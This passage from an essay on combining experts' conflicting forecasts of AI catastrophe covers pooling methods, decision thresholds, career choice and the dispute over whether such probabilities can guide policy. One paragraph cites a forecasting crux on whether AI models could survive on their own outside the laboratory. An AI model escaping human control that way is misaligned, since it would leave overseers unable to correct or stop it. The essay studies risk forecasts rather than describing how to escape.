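A pooled estimate of 10% doesn't show that hardly anyone in the 2023 study believed both sides' reasoning was half right. A layperson could instead treat each group's view as a hypothesis about which method works here. One hypothesis is that careful arguments about how AI systems acquire goals are a good guide to the future, and the other is that it is better to expect slow change until experiments show otherwise. The weights are then credences in the two hypotheses, and the layperson could report "an even chance that the risk is about 20% and an even chance that it is about 0.1%".

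The average is still 10.1%, but this version also shows how the layperson should react to news. The best crux from 2023 was the METR question about whether models can survive on their own outside the laboratory. The concerned group's median was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%, so a yes would favour the concerned group's method by 25 to 1 and raise its weight from 50% to 96%. A no would lower it to 43%. If neither group changed its own estimate, the layperson's estimate would rise to 19.2% after a yes and fall to 8.7% after a no.

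An outsider divided between the two methods can learn more from this question than Blake or Yael expected to, because the answer is mainly evidence about which method to trust, and each of them mostly trusted one already. This assumes that a group's forecasts for 2030 test the same reasoning as its forecasts for 2100, which is only partly true. A layperson should also give some probability to neither method working.

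A more radical option is not to weight the groups at all. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, describes rules that turn estimates of 20% and 40% into the interval from 20% to 40% instead of a single number. Here the interval would run from 0.12% to 20%. This preserves the disagreement, but the interval would be the same even for a person who trusts one group nine times as much as the other. It may also be too wide to guide a decision. Elkin and Pettigrew think that no single pooling method suits every purpose, which is a good reason to consider how the estimate will be used before choosing a method.

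### What a decision requires

Suppose a catastrophe would cost L units, and a measure that costs c units would cut its probability p by a fraction r. The expected benefit is r × p × L, so the measure is worth taking if

p > c / (r × L)

If the loss is 100 units, a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth and costs 0.05 units is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. Five of the six pooled results are above that threshold, and the sixth is 0.35%.

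| Cost | Cut in the risk | Worth taking above | Pooled results above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | a tenth | 0.5% | 1.7%, 4.1%, 7.9%, 10.1%, 16.0% |
| 0.5 | a tenth | 5% | 7.9%, 10.1%, 16.0% |
| 5 | a half | 10% | 10.1%, 16.0% |

The 0.35% comes from giving the concerned group 20% of the weight and taking the geometric mean. If that 20% is a credence that the group is right, the result is a poor basis for a decision. The measure would be worth 2 units if the group is right and 0.012 if the sceptics are, so its expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.012, or about 0.41, which is eight times the cost. Mennen argues more generally that decisions depend on probabilities rather than on the logarithms of odds. If the weight is read as a credence, anybody who gives the concerned group at least a 2% chance of being right should take the measure.

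Not all the sceptics needed this argument. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one who thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. That is true for the cheapest measure in the table, but the other two are worth taking at 25% and not at 1%.

These thresholds depend on how well the measure works. If it cut the risk by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the threshold for the cheap measure would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and a measure that increased the risk wouldn't be worth taking at any probability. Two people who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about a law because one of them doubts that it would help.

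The size of the loss is also open to argument. If somebody counts everyone who might ever live, the loss could be a million units instead of 100, and the cheap measure would be worth taking even at the most sceptical participant's 0.0001%. The differences between the estimates would then no longer affect the decision. That should make a layperson suspicious of the calculation, because it would justify the same measure against almost any imaginable danger.

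Differences between risk estimates that don't affect the case for a cheap policy can still change which career is better. Consider someone choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention who believes that a pandemic has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as one from AI. If they could remove the same share of the risk in either field, AI safety is the better choice when the risk from AI is above 1%. If their training in biology would let them remove five times as large a share of the risk from pandemics, the risk from AI has to be above 5%, and only half of the six pooled results are that high. The layperson who felt pressed to borrow money for a machine learning degree faced a choice of this kind. But people can try a career before committing to it, and they may learn more about how useful they would be from a few months of part-time work than from refining the percentages further.

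### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such figures at all. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI catastrophe has no suitable set of them. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as scientists can for an asteroid whose orbit they know, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and they think that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement. They argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't help much, because it comes from questions that were not about extremely rare events.

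Plenty of evidence supports them, including the enormous effect that wording had on the public's estimates of existential risk. Participants in the 2022 tournament also saw a list of seven earlier AI estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have influenced their answers. Some people who think the danger is large share the complaint. Dickens, whose own estimate was 50%, thought it unclear whether anyone could learn anything from the tournament, and Metaculus's forecasts of existential risk seemed to him to contradict one another.

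Supporters of such estimates reasonably reply that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid making a judgement. A government that rejects the cheap measure, while agreeing about its cost, its effect and the size of the loss, is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%. That figure needs justification as much as 10% does. Unreliable estimates may be too low as well as too high, so their unreliability is no reason to treat the risk as zero.

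Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this into a case for resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with harm whatever its source. The two sides then nearly agree on cheap measures, because a policy that is justified at both 1.7% and 16% doesn't depend on the exact estimate.

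Governments sometimes act even though experts have not agreed on a probability of catastrophe. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's ninth survey closed, the United States ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models.

The objection is strongest against measures that sacrifice a lot. The last row of the table describes one that halves the risk but sacrifices 5% of everything at stake. With equal weights, it passes if we average the probabilities, which puts the risk at 10.1%, but fails badly if we average the odds, which puts it at 1.7%. A government that relied on the 10.1% to impose such a measure would be basing its decision on the choice of formula. It would first need better evidence about the risk or about a way to reduce it that sacrifices less.
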